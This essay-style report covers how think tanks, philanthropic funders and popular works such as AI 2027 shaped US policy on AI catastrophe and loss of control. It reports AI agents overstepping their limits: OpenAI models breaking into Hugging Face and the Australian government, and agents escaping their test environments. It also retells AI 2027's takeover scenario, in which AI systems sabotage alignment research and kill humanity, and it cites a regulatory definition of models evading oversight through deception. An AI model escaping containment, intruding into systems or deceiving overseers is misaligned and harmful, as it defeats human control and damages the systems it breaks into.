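Allen also hosted *The AI Policy Podcast*, which covered SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. One of the catastrophic risks it covers is a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage. These thresholds are far below extinction, but the law addresses loss of control, a risk previously discussed in essays. In January 2026 the podcast covered a similar bill from New York.

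The Trump administration wanted to override state laws on AI. In *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, Mehta urged it to wait until Congress had passed a federal law. He thought Congress should draw on lessons from the states and on areas of growing agreement, such as the documents in which companies describe their models' abilities and safeguards. He warned that overriding state laws before then would make Americans trust AI even less and make it harder for the country to lead abroad. A reader worried about extinction could support the whole proposal, though Mehta defended it on other grounds.

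### "Between Acceleration and P(Doom)"

In June 2026 a CSIS newsletter, *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*, directly addressed the existential-risk debate. "P(doom)" is slang, popularised by AI researchers and forum members, for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The newsletter does not explain the term, so its author evidently expected readers who work on trade, technology and economic security to know it. This is modest evidence that the vocabulary had spread beyond the people who popularised it.

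The author disagrees both with people who want to build AI as fast as possible and with those who fear for civilisation. The author says both groups imagine AI arriving everywhere at once, "like a flood", when it is spreading unevenly through the economy. The evidence comes from the labour market in the first half of 2026. Builders of data centres were in demand and top AI engineers earned extremely high salaries, while paralegals, junior analysts and insurance adjusters faced an uncertain future. Employment had stayed remarkably stable in the occupations most exposed to AI, yet technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by the end of May.

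These figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would eliminate office jobs almost immediately, but they have little to do with p(doom). The argument for existential risk requires only one sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals, which could exist while most insurance adjusters still had their jobs. Rising unemployment would not show that the argument was right, either.

The newsletter recommends policies that would help "regardless of how fast AI moves", including more electricity, better mathematics teaching and more cybersecurity specialists. It also promotes the "AI Homestead", a proposal Navin Girishankar of CSIS published in May to help the middle class gain skills, start businesses and share in AI's profits. The name refers to the law under which Abraham Lincoln's government gave settlers land in the West. According to the newsletter, Lincoln asked who would benefit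 from westward expansion rather than whether it was good or bad. That is a reasonable way to think about AI's profits, but the newsletter does not address whether building a superintelligent system would be good or bad in the first place.

### Containment failures in 2026

In another CSIS article from June 2026, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Mehta and his colleague Lauryn Williams sharply criticized the government for letting companies decide whether to show it their models before release. Trump had signed the order, which dealt with the cybersecurity risks of AI, on 2 June, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. An earlier draft would have given officials up to 90 days to examine a model. The final version gave them 30, after technology executives and some of the president's advisers objected.

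Mehta and Williams thought the order would change little, since the leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. They also questioned why the Treasury, rather than the government's cybersecurity specialists, would lead a new clearinghouse for software flaws. They based their case for stronger regulation on public opinion. Polls showed that Americans doubted AI's benefits, worried about their jobs and wanted federal rules even if this somewhat slowed innovation. AI companies' high valuations depended on the expectation that almost everyone would use their products, so public distrust threatened the industry.

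This argument does not involve extinction. Unusually, the think tank was telling officials what the public already believed. Mehta and Williams may have underestimated the administration's willingness to intervene, because by 9 July the podcast was reporting that Trump had lifted export controls on Fable, another of Anthropic's models.

Events that summer brought *The AI Policy Podcast* closer to the concerns of the existential-risk movement. Mehta had become its host when Allen left CSIS in April, as CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* announced. The 23 July episode covered a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two weeks later Mehta covered three more hacking incidents and "Pace the Frontier", a campaign for slower AI development. Later in August he discussed OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training and devoted an episode to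 "containment failures", cases in which AI agents get out of the environments meant to hold them. Five of the ten episodes between 9 July and 3 September had titles about hacking incidents, containment or the pause in training.

Earlier in the year, the episodes had mostly covered chips, the armed forces and government policy. The change of host might explain part of the difference, since Mehta had worked at two AI companies and Allen at the Pentagon. The incidents probably explain more, because a podcast about AI policy could hardly have ignored them.

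CSIS continued both this coverage and its older work in the autumn. On 21 September, Mehta and Christopher Collins published a report on what the state of global AI governance meant for a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Its October podcasts covered OpenAI agents that had hacked the Australian government, protests against data centres, a Russian drone, and a draft safety bill from Anthropic. Judging by the titles, CSIS's scholars now treated AI systems that escape control as one of several practical problems of security and law.

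### Who heard it

CSIS reaches fairly few people directly. Castfox, a podcast directory, estimates that CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* has a regular audience of between 15,001 and 40,000, but does not explain how it arrived at that range. If the estimate is roughly right, the audience is about the size of the mailing list that receives LessWrong's curated posts.

Mehta reaches many more people through the press. In 2026 he appeared on NPR, Bloomberg and a Fox streaming channel, and the *Los Angeles Times* quoted him in an article about how fears of an AI breakthrough had forced the United States and China to talk. Other stories featuring or quoting him covered Trump's executive order, the president's plan to appoint an AI czar, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, data centres, the software company Palantir and Chinese humanoid robots. Someone who followed these stories would probably have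 learned much more about AI policy than about extinction.

CSIS most wants to reach officials, but its influence on them is hard to measure. Its description of its work mentions testimony and private briefings but no bill, vote or official that these changed. Schumer's speech is CSIS's best-documented contact with a powerful legislator on this subject, and he arrived with his plan already written.

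On this record, CSIS mostly relayed alarm that had begun elsewhere. Frank started from the extinction statement, Allen asked Kelly about the pause letter, and the 2026 podcasts followed incidents that the companies had caused. CSIS's scholars and guests usually recast the alarm in terms already familiar in Washington, such as terrorism, competition with China, jobs or public trust in new products.

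This probably reduced the attention that officials gave to extinction itself, though it may also have made them more willing to act. A legislator who would be embarrassed to give a speech about superintelligence can safely support tests for dangerous models, and some of those tests would also help detect a system that was escaping control. But a rule designed to prevent misuse can miss loss of control, because a company might stop every terrorist from using its model and still fail to notice that the model was working against the company.

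### Five other organisations

Schumer had told the audience at CSIS that he wanted sceptics at his forums. One of those at the doomsday session in December 2023 was Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. She gave the senators a written statement against basing policy on speculative catastrophes. Technology companies help to fund the foundation, and its position suits them, but Andrew Ng and other computer scientists held similar views. Her invitation shows that a think tank can join the debate about extinction to reduce alarm. It also shows that the subject had gained enough standing for senators to seek arguments against it.

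Brookings, one of Washington's oldest and best-known think tanks, has also been cautious. In a 2025 Brookings essay on whether AI's existential risks are real, Mark MacCarthy doubted that superintelligence was close but supported alignment research. An official could accept this position without choosing between Yudkowsky and his critics. Brookings' scholars also influence other think tanks. Frank relied on West for his account of the Senate hearing and on another Brookings researcher, Alex Engler, for information on the agencies' missing plans. Brookings returned to the question in September 2026 with *Is the AI existential threat real*, a collection of its scholars' views.

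CNAS, which specialises in defence, takes very advanced AI seriously but studies mainly how it would affect the balance of power. Its *Superpowers and AGI* offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as artificial general intelligence (AGI) develops. A few years earlier, a Washington defence think tank that published on AGI would have risked looking foolish. In the 2025 fiscal year, CNAS received at least $500,000 each from Amazon, Northrop Grumman, a Pentagon office for AI, and Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving does not appear among CSIS's largest foundation donors. Coefficient Giving's money may have helped to put AGI on the agenda at CNAS, but the donor list can't show that, and a defence think tank would have had its own reasons to study a technology that both superpowers were racing to build.

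The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons, has gone further by working with a campaigning organisation. It has partnered with the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, to study how AI could affect other global dangers, including nuclear war. The partnership gives the institute a respected ally with decades of experience in arms control. It also makes the federation's work weaker evidence that independent experts have come to share the institute's view, since the two organisations were working together from the start.

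The Institute for Security and Technology approaches AI from cybersecurity. In its *Rapid Reaction*, IST experts criticised the June 2026 executive order on some of the same grounds as Mehta and Williams. Nicholas Leiserson called it "simultaneously necessary, insufficient, and misguided" in how it divided the work among agencies, and objected to putting the Treasury in charge when neither AI nor cybersecurity was among its main skills. He wanted the government to do more about old, vulnerable software and the large number of worthless AI-written bug reports. Specialists like these can also work on loss of control without taking a position on extinction, because when an AI agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into someone else's computer, the victim has to find the intruder, shut it out and repair the damage either way.

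## Philanthropic funding, RAND and the 2023 US executive order on AI

RAND, a think tank that has researched national security since the 1940s, was more directly involved in American AI policy than CSIS. It helped the White House with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs. RAND had accepted millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risk. Critics see this as the clearest case of a small, rich network turning its fears into policy.

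The accusation goes back to two articles in Politico. According to Fortune (2023), the October 2023 article reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The December article described RAND's work on the executive order. Public records confirm much of what Politico reported about the money but are less clear about its effect.

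### The donors

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds work on malaria as well as AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

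The grant lists of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, include six gifts to RAND:

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training in technology policy, research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training in technology policy, research fund | Good Ventures |
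| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, graduate school, research on China, research fund | Good Ventures |

These add up to $32 million. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 alone, but that total includes grants on any subject.

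In all six cases the donors let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money. They already knew him well. He had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and had then worked in Biden's White House. Because his views were already like the donors' own, they had little need to tell him what to write, and the gifts are poor evidence that they changed his mind.

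According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the May 2025 gift. This links the money to Yudkowsky's circle, because Muehlhauser ran MIRI when it decided to do less public outreach.

### How a fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who know about AI or biotechnology and places them in government offices and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, formerly of CSET, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon funds the fellow to work there full time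 for one or two years. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

A senator's office therefore gains a specialist at little or no cost. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows outside organisations to lend staff to the government and keep paying them, though the government sometimes reimburses the organisations. When Matheny brought Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, from CSET to the White House, Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers thus paid for his work, although a donor had built up the centre that employed him.

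Fellows do ordinary staff work. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who studied Russian biotechnology, technology infrastructure in Africa and how to audit AI tools for fairness, and one who helped run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests. Others worked on subjects closer to the donors' interests. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes one who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department. It reports nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

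Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. The overlap in time suggests that the fellow may have influenced the bill, but if Banks was already worried about China, he might have wanted both the bill and the fellow for that reason.

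Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and refuses money from donors who want particular outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine that summarised Politico's report. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

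These replies address the charge that donors give fellows orders, but not the subtler charge that donors affect policy by deciding which kinds of expert Congress can have for free. Horizon trains specialists in AI and biotechnology, two of Open Philanthropy's main concerns, so an office that needs help with housing or pensions has to look elsewhere. The effect can also outlast the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

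Horizon also has other sources of money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports $30.1 million in grants to Horizon, based on tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or about 39%. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy individuals, so the filings don't identify the original donors.

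### How RAND's draft reached the White House

An executive order needs no vote in Congress. The president's staff write it, agencies and lawyers comment, and the president signs it. A draft from outside can save an official weeks of work, especially if it comes from someone who knows what the White House can legally do. RAND had such people in Matheny, who had left the White House in June 2022, and his colleague Jeff Alstott, who had worked there on technology and national security. Buchanan still worked at the White House.

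Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner. A hostile letter by Senator Ted Cruz, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), gives two other accounts of RAND's role. It cites a Politico report that Alstott and others at RAND supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security, and a statement by RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), Hiday describes RAND's job as researching important topics and sharing the results.

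RAND was certainly involved in the executive order, because its own president described its role. The extent of that role is disputed, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without comparing RAND's drafts with the final order.

### Where the reporting threshold came from

Section 4 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a reporting rule based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report them if the machines shared a data centre and a fast network and could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

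A cluster exactly at that limit, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the threshold for models in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about a month. The two rules thus covered the largest training runs and the few places where a company could finish one quickly. Journalists sometimes confused the two. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, gave the 10²⁶ figure as operations per second, which would describe a computer a million times faster than the cluster limit.

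Earlier texts contain most of the rule's parts:

| Date | Text | Proposal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Matheny's Senate testimony | Report large clusters, training runs and models | 1,000 chips; 10²⁷ bit operations; 100 billion parameters |
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Treat larger models as possibly dangerous | 10²⁶ operations, as an example |
| September 2023 | Alstott's Senate testimony | Report clusters; secure and assess the largest models | 10,000 chips; 10²⁶ operations |
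| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Report clusters, training, security measures and test results | 10²⁰ operations per second; 10²⁶ operations |

Matheny's testimony most closely matches the order's legal method. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry, to require reports, and the order did this six months later. He set his threshold in operations on single bits, and the number is ten times the order's. If one operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit operations, his threshold comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, which is fairly close to the order's.

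The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations appeared in print before RAND proposed it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models, used that number as an example and estimated that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. The paper listed the advantages of such a limit: it is simple and objective, companies know before training whether they will cross it, and anyone who can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply. It also described the main weakness, which is that the same amount of computing produces a more capable model as training methods improve, so a fixed limit would miss a growing number of dangerous systems.

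Alstott (2023) proposed the same number in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* on 19 September. RAND may have taken it from the July paper, or both may have taken it from a wider discussion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that various scholars and AI laboratories had supported such a threshold. The number was also a natural choice because it was round and, as Alstott described it, several times larger than any earlier system. The similarity between the texts is good evidence that RAND helped get the reporting rule into the order, but it can't show that RAND invented the threshold.

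### What the White House left out

The order was weaker than Alstott's recommendations, although Cruz wrote that it included all six. Alstott wanted companies to keep their largest models secure against theft, but the order only made them report what security they had. He also wanted independent assessors to examine those models before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and he suggested that the government could hold back unsafe ones. The order asked for test results but gave nobody the power to stop a release.

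*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that mandatory reports would still push companies to test and secure their models, because a company that reported doing neither would look irresponsible. That may be true, but reporting requirements are much weaker than what RAND proposed. Critics had accused Open Philanthropy of seeking a licensing system that would entrench the companies it was close to, but the order did not create one.

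The order did address loss of control. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation", and companies had to report tests of whether a model could copy itself. LessWrong's members had discussed these ideas for years before they became categories in a federal reporting rule. But the definition listed evasion of oversight after weapons and cyberattacks, and section 4 was only one part of the order, which also covered jobs, discrimination, privacy, consumer protection and competition. Some people had feared that long-term risks would crowd out present harms, but that did not happen in this text.

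### Who stood to gain

Cruz accused RAND of serving AI companies. He pointed out that Matheny belonged to the trust that oversees Anthropic, and that Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board. These were conflicts of interest for a think tank advising on rules for those companies. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the companies' "charitable arm". Neither company owns or funds it, though Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and its main donor invested in Anthropic.

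The order's reporting rule applied only to models that cost around $100 million to train, so Anthropic and OpenAI had to file reports and most start-ups did not. Industry critics objected mainly to this threshold. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist at the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using computing power as a measure of risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute agreed that the threshold was imperfect but called it the best measure available.

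Export controls on chips fit Cruz's suspicion better. Buchanan helped design them, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

### Industry's money

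People from the technology industry had used the same method earlier. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discussed another Politico report, which found that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. So the existential-risk movement was not alone in using privately funded staff, though its donors did so on a large scale. These donors also funded new organisations. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported in October 2023 that several well-funded AI think tanks had recently appeared in the city, most of them linked to effective altruism.

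Industry lobbying involves larger sums. Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, while the listed gifts to RAND averaged about $15 million a year in 2023 and 2024. The comparison is rough because Meta lobbied on privacy, competition and much else besides AI, and the gifts to RAND paid for research and training, which the law does not count as lobbying. Funding someone who drafts policy inside an agency may also influence policy more, per dollar, than paying a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting.

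Companies and their leaders can also spend money on politicians directly. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's second inaugural fund, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. In August 2025 Horowitz's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The group had more than $100 million, over three times the total of the six gifts to RAND.

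### Revocation and return

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as his party's platform had promised, when its main threshold of 10²⁶ operations was only beginning to matter. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above that threshold. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about two publicly available models exceeded it, and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Officials may have learned of some models earlier through the order's requirement to report planned training.

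*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that governments can run a reporting system of this kind, but notes that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to hide something. The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers.

The federal government returned to the problem in June 2026 with Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret tests of what they can do. This avoids the main weakness of a computing-power threshold, but a company can't be sure before training whether its model will be covered. After Anthropic's Mythos showed what the most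 powerful models could do to computer security, an administration hostile to Biden's order concluded that it also needed to know about such models, which suggests that some version of the policy might have come about without RAND.

The network also survived the attacks on it. The latest listed gift to RAND came four months after the revocation. According to a Rutgers University notice, Horizon was accepting applications until August 2026 for fellows who would start work in 2027.

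### Whether officials needed the public

The export controls of October 2022 are the best evidence that a small group can change policy without public awareness. In an interview with Gregory Allen for CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan praised Biden and his national security adviser for listening to "a bunch of tech folks" before ChatGPT, when few people were thinking about AI. A handful of officials had become convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI, and that the United States and its allies controlled the supply of chips.

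But they did not need to convince anyone that AI might cause human extinction. China was using American chips to modernise its armed forces, which officials already accepted as a reason to act, and Buchanan said that this was "kind of all you need" to make the case. When Allen asked whether more powerful general-purpose models had been part of the reason for the policy, Buchanan would speak only for himself. The policy served people who worried about an AI race with China and some who worried about AI itself.

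The 2023 order probably owed more to public attention. Before ChatGPT, the administration's main public document on domestic AI policy was a set of nonbinding principles. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and after the open letters and Senate hearings, Biden signed an order that imposed reporting requirements on companies. The models had also improved, so the sequence doesn't prove that the attention caused the order, but a president has more reason to sign a long order on a subject that voters and foreign leaders keep raising. RAND and Buchanan then had proposals ready.

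Public support may matter more for keeping a policy than for getting one. In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation. Advisers can persuade a president in private, but a law needs votes from hundreds of legislators who answer to voters. Congress did not turn the reporting rule into law, and Trump revoked the order nine months after the warning.

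## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: two works of 2025 for general readers

In 2025 two groups of writers connected to LessWrong tried to reach voters directly. In April the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI escapes human control within three years. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its conclusion. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and a senator met Yudkowsky and Soares, but it is much harder to find out how many ordinary readers changed their minds.

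### The story in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the sequel to a 2021 LessWrong post in which Daniel Kokotajlo guessed how AI would develop over the next five years. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that someone who missed the date might take the post for a slightly garbled history of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post. He left in 2024 after a public quarrel with the company and founded the AI Futures Project.

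His co-author Eli Lifland explained their aims in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like, and that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen developed most of the content. Alexander spent far less time on it but rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks probably contributed a great deal to the story's success.

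The story in AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, as AI models are getting better at programming. By early 2026, AI software improves 1.5 times as fast with their help as it would with people working alone. A year later the leading American company, called OpenBrain in the story, has almost automated programming, and China steals its model, leaving OpenBrain with a rival only a few months behind. OpenBrain's AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed up the research again. By the end of 2027 they are superintelligent.

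In *AI 2027*, the AI systems develop goals of their own and show signs of sabotaging alignment research. An employee quits and leaks a memo about this to *The New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, and the reader can choose between two endings.

In *AI 2027*, if the committee votes to keep racing, the AI builds successors that share its goals. Companies and governments give it more and more work because it is so capable, and robots build factories that produce more robots. The United States and China agree to trust a jointly designed AI, without realising that both countries' systems are misaligned. By 2030 the AI no longer needs people and kills almost all of them with a biological weapon. Drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

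In the other ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design, and the design works. The authors considered this ending less likely. They had tried to write a happy ending in which the world had much longer to solve alignment, but couldn't think of a realistic political path to it.

Lifland also has doubts about the unhappy ending. He puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone below 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote *AI 2027*. Keeping people alive would take very little of such a system's resources, so even slight concern for them might be enough for it to spare them. A detailed story can follow only one outcome at a time, however, and a reader who has just read about the drones could easily miss how unsure Lifland and his co-authors were.

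### How the authors arrived at 2027

The story came with five research supplements. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which attracted the most criticism, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". It defined this as an AI that does the programming for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer at the company.

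Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. One starts from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds, at a chosen rate, on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025 the best public model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, and they estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

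Nikola Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about a month and a half of work, or roughly 250 hours. That is 1,000 times 15 minutes, which takes ten doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take 45 months and finish in December 2028. But the forecasters gave a 40–45% chance to a faster trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take

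4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 29 months,

and finish in August 2027. The full simulation also allowed for the time needed to make the AI cheaper and faster, and for AI's help with its own development.

The other method starts from a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on these tasks, then added time for the things that make real work harder, such as enormous codebases and vague instructions. Lifland and Jurkovic also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. Each date below is a median, meaning the forecaster saw a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by then.

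| April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| RE-Bench method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Final judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

AI 2027 uses a date close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing, but 2027 was nobody's final estimate. Moving the date by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

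### The criticism of the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which mainly criticises the supplement's faster trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, the same time that the steady trend needs for ten. The curve therefore reaches infinity before the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date in the simulation was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

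Titotal accepts that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be useful for a few years, but questions whether there was good reason to choose this one. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two, but admitted that this might not be true of AI. Titotal doubts that it is, because language models learn from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones. In titotal's own comparison, six different curves all arguably fitted the data, and their predictions for when the superhuman coder would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

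The authors agreed with some of this. They dropped one argument for the faster trend and apologised for a graph on Twitter that misrepresented their model. They also found a bug that had made the RE-Bench method's median about nine months too early. Lifland's revised models in May 2025 gave medians of 2029 and 2030. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's replacement, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original.

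Lifland told AXRP that titotal was right about several faults but too dismissive of the whole exercise. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. These are reasonable answers to a critic who wants better forecasts, but they don't address titotal's worry that readers saw the graphs and mistook a set of guesses for rigorous research. In December 2025, eight months after most people had read the forecast, the authors added a disclaimer that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

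### Who read it

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, by the AI Futures Project's own count, and 166,000 watched the team's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI, and a YouTube video about the story, made by someone outside the team, got millions of views. Lifland had put the chance of a response this large at only about 10%. The project has also run more than 30 role-playing exercises based on the story, whose participants included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from the leading laboratories.

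JD Vance is the best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That May the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), and then interviewed Vance, who said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

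LessWrong's members disagreed about what this meant. One thought the story had failed, since Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Another replied that it was remarkable for a vice-president to discuss a pause at all. Vance's answer doesn't show that the story changed his mind, and in the story, too, the race with China prevents a pause. The administration later reconsidered AI safety, but Platformer attributes this to a new AI model.

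Most readers remembered AI 2027 for its date. Lifland thinks the title was partly responsible, and he was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, although the project offered $2,500 for them. When the project later published longer timelines, newspapers reported that the predicted catastrophe had been delayed. A typical headline was the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that such articles compared the project's old most likely year with its new median. The two can be far apart, because a forecaster may think 2027 more likely than any other single year but less likely than all the later years combined.

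The complaint was fair, but the authors had helped cause the confusion. In launch week Kokotajlo told a newspaper columnist that they predicted AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). By then his median forecast was 2028. A footnote on the website explained the difference, but newspaper readers would have seen only the quotation.

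### A plan to slow down, and a shorter forecast

In August 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI to the end of 2029, and in January 2026 he moved it to December 2030. The next month, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In April, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo changed his date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

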